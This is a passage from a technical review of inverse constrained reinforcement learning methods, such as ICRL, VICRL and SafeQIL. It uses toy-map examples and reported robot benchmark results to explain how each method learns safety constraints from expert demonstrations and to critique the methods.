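Papadopoulos and Vouros criticise the product because a single unfamiliar step can cause a whole trajectory to be treated as unsafe. This may make the agent too conservative, and the agent gains nothing by returning to safety afterwards. They also describe the opposite failure, in which a high reward outweighs several steps with outputs around 0.5. Their own method, SafeQIL, evaluates individual steps instead.

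The alternative is to add up a cost for each step, either $1-\phi(s,a)$ or, in a version from Liu and colleagues' survey, $-\log\phi(s,a)$. A sum doesn't level off at 1, so the agent can always lower it by behaving better at one more step. But small departures from $\phi=1$ still add up. With $1-\phi$, the trajectory with 0.99 everywhere has a total cost of 10, while the one with a single clear violation has a total of about 1. A sum therefore works well only if the classifier's output on normal behaviour is very close to 1, or if the cost limit allows for the length of the task.

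Baert and colleagues use a discounted sum and change the model of the expert to account for random outcomes. Under the original model, the expert chooses a trajectory, which is reasonable only if actions have predictable results. Suppose the expert can take a sure reward of 6 or a gamble that pays 10 or 0 with equal probability. The gamble is worth 5 on average, so a sensible expert declines it. But a model that weights each outcome by its probability and by $e^{R}$ predicts the gamble 96% of the time, because $e^{10}$ is so much larger than $e^{6}$. Each refusal then looks like strong evidence that the gamble is forbidden, adding 3.3 to the log-likelihood of a ban.

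Baert and colleagues' model is based on causal entropy, which measures how random each action is given only what the expert knows at the time. The model compares the gamble's average of 5 with the sure 6 and predicts that the expert will gamble 27% of the time, so a refusal adds only 0.3. This model is better for driving, because nobody can predict exactly what other drivers will do.

### Other ways to train and use the classifier

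Liu and colleagues' benchmark compares four methods that differ in how they train the classifier and how the policy uses its output: Anwar and colleagues' ICRL, binary classifier constraint learning (BC2L), generative adversarial constraint learning (GACL) and variational inverse constrained reinforcement learning (VICRL).

| Method | How the classifier learns | How the policy uses the output $\phi$ |
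|---|---|---|
| ICRL (Anwar and colleagues) | Maximises the likelihood of the demonstrations, with a term against forbidding too much | Cost of $1-\phi$, with a Lagrange multiplier |
| BC2L | Ordinary classification of expert steps against policy steps | Cost of $1-\phi$, with a Lagrange multiplier |
| GACL | Ordinary classification, as in GAIL | Adds $\log\phi$ to the reward, with no multiplier |
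| VICRL | Maximises the likelihood, but learns a distribution for $\phi$ at each step | Cost of $1-\phi$, with $\phi$ drawn from the distribution |

BC2L is the simplest of these methods. As in GAIL, the classifier's ideal output for each state and action depends only on how often the expert and the policy visit that pair, so the output settles at a fixed value if the policy doesn't change. ICRL's gradient would instead keep lowering the output for as long as the policy visited the pair more often than the expert did.

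The more important difference appears when the policy succeeds. Once the agent on the toy map has learned to take the detour, its steps are identical to the expert's, and an ideal binary classifier outputs 0.5 for all of them. At a cost of 0.5 per step, the expert's 7-step route costs 3.5, which would exceed any small limit. The new data also contain no visits to the short route, so they give the classifier no evidence that it is bad. In ICRL, matching behaviour produces no gradient, so the classifier can keep what it has learned. In practice, networks change gradually and training stops before the binary classifier reaches this ideal, which may be why BC2L often produces a usable policy.

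GACL uses the same kind of classifier but adds the logarithm of the classifier's output to the reward. An output near 0 gives a very large penalty, but an output of 0.1 gives a penalty of only 2.3, less than the 3 units the agent gains by crossing the hazard. The output has to fall below 0.05 before the detour is the better choice. GACL has no Lagrange multiplier to raise the penalty until the agent complies. Very large penalties can also outweigh the reward for the task itself. In the benchmark's driving tests, agents trained with GACL broke the learned speed and distance rules least often but left the road much more often than agents trained with the other methods.

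Anwar and colleagues had already compared their method, ICRL, with two very similar baselines. The GAIL-based one did as well as ICRL on the original robots. They then took the constraints learned on a four-legged robot and used them to train a robot with two disabled legs and another with a different body and task. Only the ICRL constraint produced expert-level performance. With the constraints from both baselines, the new robots committed no violations but earned less reward than robots that ignored the constraint, which suggests that those constraints forbade far too much. For the robot with the different body, Anwar and colleagues made the test somewhat easier for the classifier by training it only on horizontal position, since the hidden boundary was a limit on position.

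VICRL addresses a different weakness. A single output of 0.9 can mean that the classifier has seen plenty of data and is fairly confident, or that it has seen almost none and is guessing. VICRL's network instead outputs the two parameters of a Beta distribution, a flexible distribution over numbers between 0 and 1. Beta(9, 1) and Beta(90, 10) both have a mean of 0.9, but their standard deviations are 0.09 and 0.03. Training maximises

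$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p(\mathcal{D}\mid\phi)\big]-D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(\phi)\,\|\,p(\phi)\big),$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of demonstrations, $q$ is the learned distribution and $p$ is a prior distribution chosen in advance. The first term is the familiar likelihood, averaged over possible values of $\phi$. The second keeps the distribution close to the prior unless the demonstrations justify a change, so it takes over the job of the regulariser. The policy trains against values drawn from $q$ and has to cope with all of them, which makes it more cautious where the classifier is unsure. No method was best on every task in the benchmark, although VICRL did well more consistently than the others.

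A later method by Subramanian and colleagues, described in a survey by Liu and colleagues, lets the user choose how cautious to be. It applies a Beta distribution to whole trajectories and replaces the random draw with a low quantile. At 95% confidence, Beta(9, 1) gives a score of 0.72, and Beta(90, 10) gives about 0.85. More demonstrations narrow the distribution and raise the score of safe behaviour, so the user can also see whether to collect more. The confidence still depends on the model of the expert being right.

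All of these methods use the policy's trajectories as examples of what to avoid, even though most steps in those trajectories are harmless. For example, a car that breaks the speed limit on one stretch of road drives normally everywhere else. Peng and Billard (2024) point out in *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations* that the classifier's updates conflict where the expert's and the policy's trajectories overlap. This slows training and can lead the classifier to reject steps that the expert took.

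This method treats the policy's steps as unlabelled instead of bad. It first keeps only trajectories that earn clearly more reward than the demonstration from the same starting point, since these have probably broken a rule somewhere. Within them, it labels a step as forbidden only if its average distance from the nearest demonstrated steps exceeds a threshold. An ordinary classifier then learns from these labels and the demonstrations. The threshold is a guess about how far the expert stays from danger. At zero, the method forbids nearly everything the expert did not visit, and at a high value it may miss the danger completely.

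### Learning a soft constraint

Scobee and Sastry's method fails if even one demonstration shows the expert crossing the hazard, because a constraint forbidding the hazard would then give the demonstrations a probability of 0. This is a problem if the true constraint is soft, since an expert who obeys a soft constraint may still violate it in some episodes.

*Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations* (2021) extends Scobee and Sastry's model by replacing the ban with a penalty on the reward. Suppose the expert on the toy map takes the short route in one episode out of five. With $\beta=1$, a penalty of 4.4 for entering the hazard reproduces this rate. But the penalty does not limit how often the agent enters the hazard. If a new task raises the short route's reward advantage over the detour from 3 to 6, an agent with the same penalty takes the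 short route in 83% of episodes, while an agent with a cost limit of 0.2 would still take it in 20%.

Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations*, learn a cost function that works with such a limit. They fix the limit $d$ in advance and alternate between two problems. The first finds the policy with the highest reward whose expected cost is at most $d$, and adds it to a growing set $\Pi$. The second changes the cost function to make the policies in $\Pi$ as expensive as possible without putting the expert over the limit:

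$$\max_c\ \min_{\pi\in\Pi}\ J_c(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi_E)\le d .$$

On the toy map with $d=0.2$, the first policy always takes the short route. The second problem then raises the cost of that route as far as possible while keeping the recorded expert within the limit. The expert takes the route in 20% of episodes, so the route's cost can rise to 1. The best policy under the new cost also takes the short route in 20% of episodes, so the learner matches the expert in two rounds.

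With a limit of 0.1, the cost would have been 0.5 and the final policy would have been the same. Gaurav and colleagues therefore argue that the limit can be fixed without losing anything, provided the cost function can take any value. But their network only outputs values between 0 and 1, so the choice of limit can matter. For example, a limit of 10 would never restrict an agent on the toy map, because both routes have fewer than 10 steps.

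They prove that the alternation converges to the expert's behaviour if only one policy earns the expert's reward. The practical algorithm gives up this guarantee. Instead of the cheapest policy in $\Pi$, it uses a weighted mixture $\pi_{\text{mix}}$ of all of them, and it replaces the strict condition on the expert with a penalty. The cost function then minimises

$$-J_c(\pi_{\text{mix}})+\lambda\max\big(0,\ J_c(\pi_E)-d\big)$$

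for a fixed $\lambda$. To train the policy, the algorithm first lowers its cost until it meets the limit and then improves its reward, over and over. Gaurav and colleagues prefer this to a Lagrange multiplier because multipliers tend to make training oscillate, as they did in the toy example with the soft limit.

The overlap problem appears here too, since expert-like trajectories in the mixture raise the cost while the demonstrations lower it. The algorithm estimates how common each step is in the demonstrations and gives less weight to policies and trajectories that resemble the demonstrations. This weighting improved the results only slightly. On four small tasks, the algorithm learned a cost closer to the true one than Anwar and colleagues' method did, but its repeated rounds of constrained training make it slower.

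### Resemblance to the expert is not safety

None of these classifiers is trained on examples labelled as harmful. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) describes the learned constraint as the classifier that best distinguishes the states the learner visits from those the expert visits. In their benchmark, Liu and colleagues call $\phi(s,a)$ the probability that an action is safe, where "safe" means within the support of the expert's behaviour, or something the expert might do. The output therefore measures whether a step looks like the expert's, and is evidence about harm only to the extent that the expert avoided other steps because they were harmful.

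The safe 5-step route that the expert on the toy map overlooked shows how the two can differ. Under the likelihood model, the expert would choose that route over the detour 88% of the time, even after the learner has forbidden the hazard cell. Forbidding the route as well adds 2.1 to the log-likelihood of each recording, so the learner treats the route as dangerous. The regulariser doesn't remove this ban, because it only removes bans that don't raise the likelihood.

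Classifying an unsafe state as safe is more dangerous than the reverse. If a hazardous cell lies in a corner of the map that offers no reward, neither the expert nor the policy goes there, so the classifier gets no data about it. Its output there depends on how the network happens to generalise. If a later task places the goal in that corner, the agent may go through the hazard.

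## Can the classifier be built into the agent's value estimates instead?

Training a policy against a learned cost involves three nested searches, for the cost function, the Lagrange multiplier and the policy. Each search depends on results that the other two keep changing. *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth, 2024) keeps the learned cost but removes the multiplier. SafeQIL (Papadopoulos and Vouros) puts the classifier's output into the agent's estimates of future reward, and has neither a multiplier nor a separate cost function.

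### Removing the multiplier

Hugessen and colleagues have in mind an operator who wants to replace an existing controller, such as the mix of automatic rules and human monitoring that runs a power grid. The old controller's records show safe behaviour, though not the best possible. The replacement should earn more reward within the same unwritten limits. Earlier work describes this problem as a game:

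$$\max_{c}\ \max_{\lambda\ge 0}\ \min_{\pi}\ \big[J_{r-\lambda c}(\pi_E)-J_{r-\lambda c}(\pi)\big],$$

where $J_{r-\lambda c}(\pi)$ is a policy's expected total reward minus $\lambda$ times its expected total cost. The policy changes to outscore the expert by this measure, and the cost function and the multiplier change to prevent it.

The cost and the multiplier appear only as the product $\lambda c$. If the class of cost functions contains every non-negative multiple of each of its members, then $\lambda c$ is also in the class, and a search over cost functions alone will find it. Hugessen and colleagues prove that for such a class (a convex cone), fixing the multiplier at 1 leaves the value of the game unchanged.

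An ordinary classifier doesn't meet this condition because its output stays between 0 and 1, so the class contains a cost of 0.9 but not 1.8. On the toy map, a cost of at most 1 lowers the short route's value from 6 to no lower than 5, and the agent still prefers it to the detour, which is worth 3. The multiplier has to make the cost large enough to change the agent's choice. A network with unbounded output can learn a cost of 4 for the hazard cell and needs no multiplier.

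When rewards and costs are weighted sums of the same fixed features, with any weights allowed, the whole problem is an instance of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from demonstrations. Part of that function, the task reward, is already known, so the learner only has to find the correction that explains the expert's behaviour. Yue, Wang and colleagues study the same idea, which they call inverse reward correction, in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

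Neural networks don't have fixed features, so the second result applies to them only loosely. Convex cones also aren't compact, and earlier proofs about the three-part game relied on compactness, though Hugessen and colleagues point out that those proofs often don't cover deep networks anyway. The theory therefore permits the simpler method, but we can't use the theory to predict whether it trains better.

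### What the tests of the simpler method found

An unbounded cost can make training diverge, and a negative cost would reward the agent for going somewhere the expert didn't. Hugessen and colleagues' basic version clips the cost to between 0 and 20 and rescales the rewards. Clipping breaks the cone condition and can leave the network with no gradient. Their improved version uses an output function that shrinks negative values towards zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. It also penalises the square of the cost on the expert's steps, so the cost stays near zero where the expert goes and can grow elsewhere.

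Many reinforcement learning algorithms train a critic, a network that estimates the action value $Q(s,a)$, which is the expected total reward or cost from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterwards. In their improved version, Hugessen and colleagues also train one critic for reward and another for cost, and the policy uses the difference between their estimates. The task reward stays the same throughout training while the learned cost keeps changing, so they periodically reset the last layer of the cost critic only.

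They tested the method on five simulated robots from Liu and colleagues' benchmark, most of them with a hidden limit on the robot's position, and ran each configuration five times. They measured the reward collected before the first violation in an episode and the share of episodes with a violation. The improved version did significantly better than Liu and colleagues' implementation of ICRL on all four summary statistics for reward and on three of four for violations. Most of the gain over the basic version came from the squared penalty on the expert's steps. Separate critics and resets helped a little, but only in combination. Only the cost function's learning rate needed tuning for each robot, and they tried two values for it.

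The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the multiplier. Hugessen and colleagues trained their policies with soft actor-critic (SAC), which learns from stored experience and favours policies with some randomness, whereas the ICRL baseline used PPO. When they rebuilt ICRL on SAC, none of the six combinations of learning rates they tried worked well on every robot. That could mean the multiplier makes training fragile, or that their version of ICRL needed more work. They conclude only that the simpler method can compete, and they report large differences between runs on individual robots.

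The learned cost can be reused in other tasks as a constraint with a newly trained multiplier, since a fixed penalty may be too small once the rewards change. A soft limit needs more care because the scale of the learned cost is arbitrary. On the toy map, with a learned cost of 4 per visit, a limit of 0.2 allows the hazard in 5% of episodes, instead of the 20% it would allow with a cost of 1 per visit.

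### SafeQIL's mix of reward and penalty

SafeQIL has a classifier $\phi(s)$ that estimates the probability that a state belongs with the demonstrated ones. It looks only at the state, so a reckless action in a familiar state shows up only through the states that follow. At each step, the agent's value estimate counts

$$R(s,a)=\phi(s)\,r(s,a)+\big(1-\phi(s)\big)\log\phi(s).$$

In a state that looks fully familiar, this is the task reward. In less familiar states, the task reward counts for less and the penalty $\log\phi(s)$ counts for more.

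| Classifier output $\phi(s)$ | Task reward 1 | Task reward 10 | Task reward −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.89 | 8.99 | −0.91 |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 4.65 | −0.85 |
| 0.1 | −1.97 | −1.07 | −2.17 |

For a task reward of 1, the mix is negative when $\phi$ is below about 0.45. GACL, described earlier, also adds $\log\phi$ to the reward, but it does not reduce the task reward in unfamiliar states.

The mix is a sum over steps, so it rewards the agent for returning to safety, which the product score in Anwar and colleagues' ICRL does not. Over four steps with a task reward of 1 each, an agent that starts in a state with $\phi=0.1$ and then returns to states with $\phi=0.9$ collects a total of about 0.7, while one that stays in the first state collects −7.9.

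The balance between reward and safety depends on the scale of the task reward. At $\phi=0.1$, any task reward above about 21 outweighs the penalty. SafeQIL has no cost limit or multiplier, so a designer who finds the result too dangerous has no direct way to make it safer.

### The theorem behind the cap

Papadopoulos and Vouros want unfamiliar states to look less promising than demonstrated ones, and they state this as a theorem. It replaces $\phi$ with a yes-or-no indicator of whether a state is safe and assumes that the safety penalty is never positive. For any unfamiliar step $(s,a)$ and any policy $\pi$, it then asserts that

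$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)\ \le\ \min_{(s^d,a^d)}Q^{\pi_d}(s^d,a^d),$$

where $\pi_d$ is the demonstrator's policy and $s^d$ ranges over the closest demonstrated states that the agent can reach. The reasoning is that the agent receives a penalty where the demonstrator would receive a reward, and that it can't do better than the demonstrator afterwards.

The last step is an assumption, and it may not hold. If the human hesitates on the way to the goal, an agent can easily earn a higher discounted return without leaving the demonstrated states, because driving the same path faster collects the rewards sooner.

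The minimum causes a separate problem. Suppose the demonstrator passes through cells A, B and C, earning 1 in each, and then the episode ends. Without discounting, the values are 3, 2 and 1. An unfamiliar cell with a penalty of 0.1 borders both A and C. An agent that steps from there to A and then copies the demonstrator collects 2.9, which is more than the minimum of 1. The inequality fails even though the indicator is yes-or-no and the penalty is negative.

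The algorithm also departs from the theorem's conditions by using a probability in place of the indicator. Papadopoulos and Vouros acknowledge that the inequality is then not guaranteed to hold. For example, a half-familiar state with a task reward of 10 contributes 4.65, much more than a demonstrated step worth 1.

They also assume that task rewards are non-negative and say this is no real restriction. But some total rewards in their experiments are negative, so some step rewards must have been too. For a task reward of −1, the mix is slightly better at $\phi=0.5$ than at $\phi=0.9$, so the agent has a small incentive to do something unfamiliar.

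The theorem is therefore best read as a motivation for the algorithm, which pushes the values of unfamiliar states down during training. For each state the agent has visited, it looks up a similar demonstrated state $s^*$, with its recorded action, reward $r^*$, next state $s^{*\prime}$ and next action $a^{*\prime}$, and computes a cap

$$b=r^*+\gamma\,\bar Q(s^{*\prime},a^{*\prime}).$$

Here $\bar Q$ comes from slowly updated copies of the critics. SafeQIL trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates, a common precaution against overestimating values.

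The paper's description of the lookup contradicts itself. Papadopoulos and Vouros call $s^*$ the "closest" state, but their formula and the sentence introducing it define it as the state that minimises cosine similarity. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and −1 for opposite ones, so minimising it would select the least similar demonstrated state. This is probably a slip for maximising it, but the paper doesn't make clear which version produced the results. Even maximising it would be crude, because cosine similarity ignores length. A state with every sensor reading doubled would count as identical to the original.

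### The losses and the training loop

The critics learn from four squared errors. Three of them apply to steps from the agent's own experience, and $a'$ is the action that the current policy would choose in the next state $s'$:

- **Cap:** $(1-\phi(s))\,\big[\max(0,\ Q(s,a)-b)\big]^2$ lowers the value of an unfamiliar state if it exceeds the cap.
- **Safety penalty:** $(1-\phi(s))\,\big[Q(s,a)-\log\phi(s)-\gamma\bar Q(s',a')\big]^2$ pulls the value towards the penalty plus the estimated future.
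- **Task reward:** $\phi(s)\,\big[Q(s,a)-r-\gamma\big(\bar Q(s',a')-\alpha\log\pi(a'\mid s')\big)\big]^2$ is the usual SAC error, in which $\alpha$ sets the bonus for randomness.
- **Demonstrations:** $\big[Q(s_D,a_D)-r_D-\gamma\bar Q(s'_D,a'_D)\big]^2$ applies to the recorded human steps at full weight, so the classifier can't reduce the reward for them.

Minimising the sum of the weighted errors for the safety penalty and the task reward gives the same mix of reward and penalty. The weights add up to 1, so the minimising value, apart from the randomness bonus, is $\phi r+(1-\phi)\log\phi+\gamma\bar Q(s',a')$.

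The cap then competes with this target rather than overriding it. If the mix gives a value of 10 and the cap is 5, the three errors balance at about 7.6 for a state with $\phi=0.1$ and at 9.5 for one with $\phi=0.9$. The value of an attractive but unfamiliar state can therefore stay well above its cap. The cap also applies to harmless shortcuts that the demonstrator never tried, which limits how far the agent can improve on the human.

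Training repeats a short cycle for a million steps in the environment:

1. The agent takes one step and stores it in a buffer.
2. The algorithm draws 256 steps from the buffer and 256 from the demonstrations, and looks up a cap for each of the agent's steps.
3. The classifier's output rises on the demonstrated states and falls on the agent's. An extra term, the gradient penalty, discourages abrupt changes in its output between the two groups.
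4. The critics take a step that reduces the four errors.
5. The policy shifts towards actions with high estimated value, and the slow copies of the critics move 0.5% of the way towards the current ones.

The buffer holds a million steps, as many as the whole training run, so it never discards early visits to hazards. This gives SafeQIL an advantage over BC2L, whose classifier trains only on the latest policy's steps. But the buffer also keeps all the agent's harmless steps as negative examples.

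### Results on four robot tasks

Papadopoulos and Vouros tested SafeQIL on four tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a collection of simulated robot tasks. In PointGoal1 the robot navigates among obstacles, in PointCircle2 it must not cross certain boundaries, and in CarButton1 and CarPush2 a car-like robot has to interact with objects. For each task, they recorded 40 demonstrations in which a person steered the robot with a keyboard without incurring any cost. They trained every method with three random seeds and ran 40 test episodes after each training run.

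Unconstrained SAC and PPO are baselines that ignore safety. SAC-GAIL, a version of adversarial imitation built on SAC, ignores the task reward. The researchers ran ICRL and PPO twice each, once with the method's own best settings and once with the settings that worked best for VICRL. Each cell gives the average reward, then the average cost.

| Method | PointGoal1 | PointCircle2 | CarButton1 | CarPush2 |
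|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human demonstrator | 11.39 / 0 | 24.28 / 0 | 14.11 / 0 | 7.46 / 0 |
| SAC | 27.47 / 49.15 | 58.81 / 392.20 | 19.49 / 299.27 | 1.50 / 245.36 |
| PPO, ICRL's settings | 23.64 / 60.99 | 43.24 / 250.40 | 11.70 / 460.47 | 0.44 / 316.50 |
| PPO, VICRL's settings | 26.70 / 57.17 | 32.57 / 408.74 | 11.71 / 431.77 | 0.72 / 238.63 |
| **SafeQIL** | **5.27 / 34.22** | **27.06 / 29.28** | **−3.81 / 70.11** | **−0.62 / 57.20** |
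| SAC-GAIL | 7.17 / 44.80 | 11.89 / 33.95 | 0.14 / 98.15 | 0.76 / 87.97 |
| ICRL, own settings | 23.21 / 62.60 | 28.36 / 177.88 | 0.31 / 222.01 | 0.00 / 203.10 |
| ICRL, VICRL's settings | −0.50 / 42.80 | 8.21 / 34.07 | −15.83 / 145.94 | 1.15 / 178.81 |
| VICRL | 21.87 / 62.97 | 26.29 / 5.49 | −14.12 / 34.65 | −9.05 / 55.80 |

SafeQIL's cost was lower than that of unconstrained SAC on every task, by 30% on PointGoal1 and by 77% to 93% on the others. But SafeQIL also earned much less reward. On PointGoal1, its reward was 5.27, 81% below SAC's 27.47, and on both car tasks its reward was negative.

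On three of the four tasks, SafeQIL earned less reward and caused more harm than the person whose recordings it learned from. The exception is PointCircle2, where SafeQIL's reward was higher, but by less than its standard deviation of 4.10. These results fall well short of the goal, which was to use the known reward to do better than imitation while staying as safe as the expert.

Knowing the reward also didn't give SafeQIL a clear lead over imitation. SAC-GAIL, which doesn't use the task reward, earned more reward on three of the four tasks. SafeQIL's average cost was lower on all four, but three seeds are too few to establish these differences, each of which was smaller than or about the same as the larger of the two standard deviations. On CarButton1, for example, SafeQIL's cost was 70.11 ± 72.96 and SAC-GAIL's was 98.15 ± 81.54.

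Papadopoulos and Vouros compare all the methods with SAC, but ICRL and VICRL build on PPO. On PointGoal1, the two methods had costs of about 63, compared with 60.99 and 57.17 for PPO with the same settings, so they seem ineffective. They look harmful only when compared with SAC, which had a cost of 49. On PointCircle2, VICRL reduced the cost from PPO's 408.74 to 5.49 and clearly beat SafeQIL. That task has only boundary constraints, much like the robot tasks on which researchers developed these methods.

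To rank the methods, the researchers divide the percentage drop in cost by the percentage drop in reward, both relative to SAC. On average results, SafeQIL ranks first only on PointGoal1. On CarButton1, it overtakes SAC-GAIL when the researchers raise every cost and lower every reward by one standard deviation. The ratio means little on CarPush2, where SAC earned a reward of 1.50 against the human's 7.46. Agents that ignored safety couldn't do that task either, so caution alone doesn't explain the low rewards.

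These conditions are also favourable. The researchers tuned the methods for a good balance of reward and true cost, but a learner without the cost function couldn't measure the true cost. Larger sets of demonstrations mostly made the results worse.

### Removing one part at a time

On PointGoal1, Papadopoulos and Vouros also trained six versions of SafeQIL, each with one part removed.

| Version | Reward | Cost |
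|---|---|---|
| Full SafeQIL | 5.27 ± 1.85 | 34.22 ± 2.71 |
| Cap not matched to similar states | 3.74 ± 2.52 | 30.25 ± 19.10 |
| No cap | 4.34 ± 4.41 | 29.02 ± 14.03 |
| Values forced to equal the cap | −10.62 ± 7.81 | 15.47 ± 8.67 |
| No safety penalty | 1.07 ± 0.91 | 44.99 ± 4.95 |
| No demonstration error | −3.71 ± 1.00 | 8.41 ± 3.76 |
| No task-reward error | 2.67 ± 1.78 | 15.42 ± 13.81 |

Only the safety penalty clearly reduces the cost. Without it, the cost rises to 44.99, close to that of unconstrained SAC. Removing any other part lowers the average cost, usually because the agent achieves less. Without the demonstration error, for instance, the cost is 8.41, but the reward is negative.

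The cap is the most distinctive part of the method, but the evidence for it is weak. Removing it, or no longer matching it to similar states, lowers the average cost by 4 or 5 points and the reward by 1 or 2. Papadopoulos and Vouros defend the cap by arguing that it makes the results more consistent, since the standard deviation of the cost rises from 2.71 to 14.03 without the cap and to 19.10 without the matching. But a standard deviation from three runs is very uncertain. If the results are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for the 2.71 is about 1.4 to 17, which includes the 14.03 measured without the cap.

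## What does the classifier actually learn?

The classifier only compares where the learner goes with where the expert goes, and usually many different constraints explain the difference equally well. If the expert covers every safe state, only one constraint fits. It excludes the harmful states and also those where harm has not happened yet but can no longer be prevented.

### Many constraints fit the same recordings

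On the toy map, forbidding any one, any two or all three of the cells on the short route explains the expert's detour equally well, so seven constraints fit. Suppose the map also has ten dead-end cells off both routes. The learner can forbid or allow each of these without changing the fit, which raises the number of constraints to 7 × 2¹⁰ = 7,168. The largest constraint forbids every cell the expert didn't visit.

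More recordings of the same trip don't help identify which cells are forbidden. Scobee and Sastry assume that all constraints are equally likely before any data arrive, so each cell has a 50% chance of being forbidden. Recordings of the detour show that the cells on it are allowed and practically rule out that the whole short route is free. The probability that any given cell on the short route is forbidden then rises to 4/7, or 57%, while the probability for a dead-end cell stays at 50%.

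The poster for *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Li and Liu, 2025) explains that a policy that earns more reward than the expert must break the constraint somewhere, which is the inference behind ICRL. A policy that earns the same or less may or may not break it. A perfect expert's behaviour therefore gives no evidence about unsafe states that no higher-reward route crosses.

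The learner can infer more about what is forbidden if we assume the expert acts with some randomness. Suppose the toy map has a second 7-step detour that is also worth 3. A perfect expert could take the first detour every time out of habit, so the recordings would give no information about whether the second is allowed. Under the likelihood model, the expert would split its trips evenly between the detours if both were allowed, and ten recordings of the first would have a probability of only 1 in 1,024. The learner would take this as strong evidence that the second detour is forbidden.

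### What it takes to pick one

Assuming that the reward is known removes one source of ambiguity, but the learner then mistakes any error in the reward for a constraint. Suppose the short route is muddy and takes the expert 4 units of effort that the designer's reward leaves out. The route is worth 2 to the expert, less than the detour's 3, so the expert would avoid it even if nothing prohibited it. The learner still values the route at 6, so it infers that the route is forbidden.

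Scobee and Sastry describe two ways to obtain the reward. One is to write down a generic goal, such as reaching the destination quickly or using little energy. The other is to learn the reward from recordings made before the constraint existed, as they did with walks through an empty room. In that case, the learned constraint reflects whatever changed between the two sets of recordings, which could be an obstacle on the floor but also a different group of walkers.

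The second common remedy is to prefer the least restrictive constraint that explains the data. Liu and colleagues' survey gives the example of an expert who could be avoiding any of three rows of cells. Only the middle row forces the expert to take extra steps, so the learner forbids that row and leaves the others open. This approach assumes that rules exist only where they make the expert's task harder. Many real rules don't fit this assumption, because people also avoid dangerous places they have no reason to visit.

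On the toy map, the principle requires forbidding one cell of the short route but doesn't determine which one. If the hazard is the second cell and the learner forbids the first, a later task that joins the short route halfway along can lead the agent into the hazard. Forbidding all three cells would have prevented this, but it would also have ruled out two harmless cells. The least restrictive constraint is a reasonable choice for explaining the expert compactly, but it tends to err by permitting unsafe behaviour, which is more dangerous than forbidding safe behaviour.

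The learner also needs a way to measure the size of a constraint. It can count cells in a grid, but a car's position and speed have no natural unit to count. Whoever divides them into boxes therefore decides in advance what counts as a small constraint. Stocking, McPherson and colleagues (2021), in *Discretizing Dynamics for Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference*, note that a larger forbidden region can explain more of a demonstrator's odd behaviour. They therefore recommend candidate constraints of equal size, and divide the angle and speed of a simulated pendulum into 100 equal boxes.

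Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Exploratory Inverse Constraint Inference with Generative Diffusion Verifiers*, raise three objections to choosing the smallest constraint in continuous problems. Finding it is computationally intractable. The usual substitute is a regulariser, but its results depend heavily on its weight, and it may still leave several answers. The smallest constraint also may not be the one the expert obeyed.

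Zhao and colleagues instead collect many constraints that fit and let a person choose. To avoid training a new policy for each candidate constraint, they train a diffusion model, a network that generates data by gradually removing noise, on stored trajectories from experts and non-experts. The candidate then steers the model as it generates new trajectories. If these match the expert's, the candidate joins the collection, and an extra term in the training objective pushes the next candidate away from those already found. The person choosing still needs to know the task, but may recognise a wrong constraint, such as one that forbids driving in the left lane altogether, even if they can't write down the right one.

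### The set of all consistent constraints

Theoretical work avoids the choice by studying every consistent constraint at once. For a known reward and cost limit $d$, Yue and colleagues define the set of feasible cost functions as those under which the expert's policy $\pi_E$ is optimal:

$$\mathcal{C}_E=\Big\{c:\ \pi_E\in\arg\max_\pi J_r(\pi)\ \text{ subject to }\ J_c(\pi)\le d\Big\}.$$

They also give a test for each state and action. It compares the outcome of taking the action once and then following the expert with the outcome of following the expert from the start.

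| Does the expert ever take the action? | Expected reward, compared with following the expert | Expected cost, compared with following the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Any | Must be equal |
| No | Higher | Must be higher |
| No | Equal or lower | Must be equal or lower |

The last row is stricter than the definition. Under a hard constraint, the expert's policy incurs zero cost, so the row requires every action that the expert doesn't take and that brings no extra reward to be harmless. A cost function that marks a hazard in an unrewarding part of the map would not meet this requirement, even though the expert's policy would still be optimal under it. The row therefore reintroduces the least restrictive principle and conflicts with the poster's statement that such behaviour may or may not break the constraint.

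How much data does the learner need to estimate this set? Let $S$ be the number of states, $A$ the number of actions and $\varepsilon$ the permitted error. An error of at most $\varepsilon$ means that every cost function in the true set has a counterpart within that distance in the estimated set, and vice versa. If the learner samples all states and actions evenly, then with high probability it reaches this accuracy after at most

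$$n\le\tilde{O}\!\left(\frac{\gamma^2\sigma^2\,S A}{(1-\gamma)^6\,\varepsilon^2}\right)$$

samples, where $\tilde{O}$ hides constants and logarithmic factors. The bound grows in proportion to the number of states and actions, and halving the error quadruples it. Raising $\gamma$ from 0.9 to 0.99, so that the agent looks about ten times further ahead, multiplies it by more than a million. The factor $\sigma$ grows with the highest possible cost and shrinks as the smallest reward difference between an action and the expert's behaviour grows. A forbidden shortcut that saves an hour is therefore much easier to detect than one that saves a second.

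For a grid of 100 cells with four actions, $\gamma=0.99$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the bound is about $4\times10^{16}$ times $\sigma^2$, before including the hidden factors. It helps explain what makes the problem hard, but it isn't useful for planning how much data to collect. Yue and colleagues also derive a bound for methods that learn a correction to the reward instead of a separate cost. This bound is smaller by a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, or 10,000 in this example. Both are upper bounds, so the comparison suggests that the correction is easier to learn but doesn't prove it.

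Sampling evenly wastes effort on unpromising states. Yue, Li and Liu propose two exploration strategies. The first visits the states and actions where the estimated constraint is most uncertain. The second does the same but considers only policies that could plausibly be optimal, and it recovered constraints better than six other methods in their tests.

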